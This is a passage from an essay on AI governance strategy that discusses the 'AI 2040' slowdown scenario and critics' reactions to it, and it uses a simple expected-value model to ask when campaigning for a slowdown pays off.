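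In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a detailed version of the most ambitious plan. In it, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course but does not predict it, and calls it "plausible enough to aim for". Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries develop AI gradually. The economy in the scenario still roughly doubles every year, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, counts Greenblatt among the people behind the plan. This is consistent with Greenblatt's earlier advice that most people prepare for the likely world, since he can give that advice and still help describe a better one.

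The announcement claims that the plan is worth aiming for, not that it is likely. That is a claim about how much effort could achieve, which is the number that separates the two worlds in the model. A written scenario can't settle that number, because the politicians in it can be made to accept the danger whenever the plot requires it. One reader who admired the scenario complained that it assumes political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the world by 2028, and that it neglects an obvious alternative, in which the government simply takes over the AI companies. Semafor reports more basic criticism from people who want faster development and don't accept that superintelligence would be so dangerous. Better planning for a slowdown wouldn't persuade them, because they don't want one.

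A detailed plan can still make an option easier to take seriously, as the climate modellers' pathways did for carbon removal. It also gives critics something specific to attack. For example, the reader's objection about nationalisation would have been hard to make against a general call for cooperation.

### When optimism is the mistake

Misplaced optimism can also do harm, by keeping people at work on a measure that has little chance of success. In the model's second world, effort adds very little. If all 100 people wrongly believe they are in the first world, they spend 1,000 units of effort and raise the chance of success from 2% to 7%. Success is worth 100 to each of them, or 10,000 in total, so the five-point increase is worth 500 and the group has a net loss of 500. In the first world, the same effort adds 30 points, worth 3,000, for a net gain of 2,000.

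A group that doesn't know which world it is in should therefore try if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance of being in the first one. This low threshold supports Grace's view that people dismissed a slowdown too quickly. But if a failed campaign also provokes a backlash that sets the group back another 1,000, the threshold rises to about 43%.

A successful campaign can also do damage if the measure is bad. Carlsmith worries most that an international system strong enough to stop secret AI projects would put dangerous power in a few hands, especially if one country enforced it through military superiority. A slowdown might also constrain democracies more than dictatorships, or last so long that the world suffers another disaster that safe AI could have prevented. Advocates who have spent years hearing that their measure is impossible may find it harder to notice such problems, because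 they are used to defending its feasibility.

Confidence in one measure can also draw people away from others. Some advocates of a ban argue that people worried about AI should give up technical safety research and campaign instead. Carlsmith disagrees because he thinks that research would help in many realistic situations, with or without a slowdown. If everyone followed the advocates' advice and the ban then failed, the world would have neither the ban nor the research.

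People don't have to commit all their effort at the start. In the model, 30 people could work for a while at a cost of 300. That would raise the chance of success to 11% in the first world but only 3.5% in the second. One attempt to pass a law wouldn't show them which world they were in, because it would probably fail in either. They would have to look for earlier signs that their effort was making a difference, such as a committee agreeing to hold a hearing, a former opponent asking for a draft, or an inspection method working in a trial. They would also need to decide in advance how many of these signs to expect, and by when, because people who have spent years on a measure can nearly always find a reason to continue.
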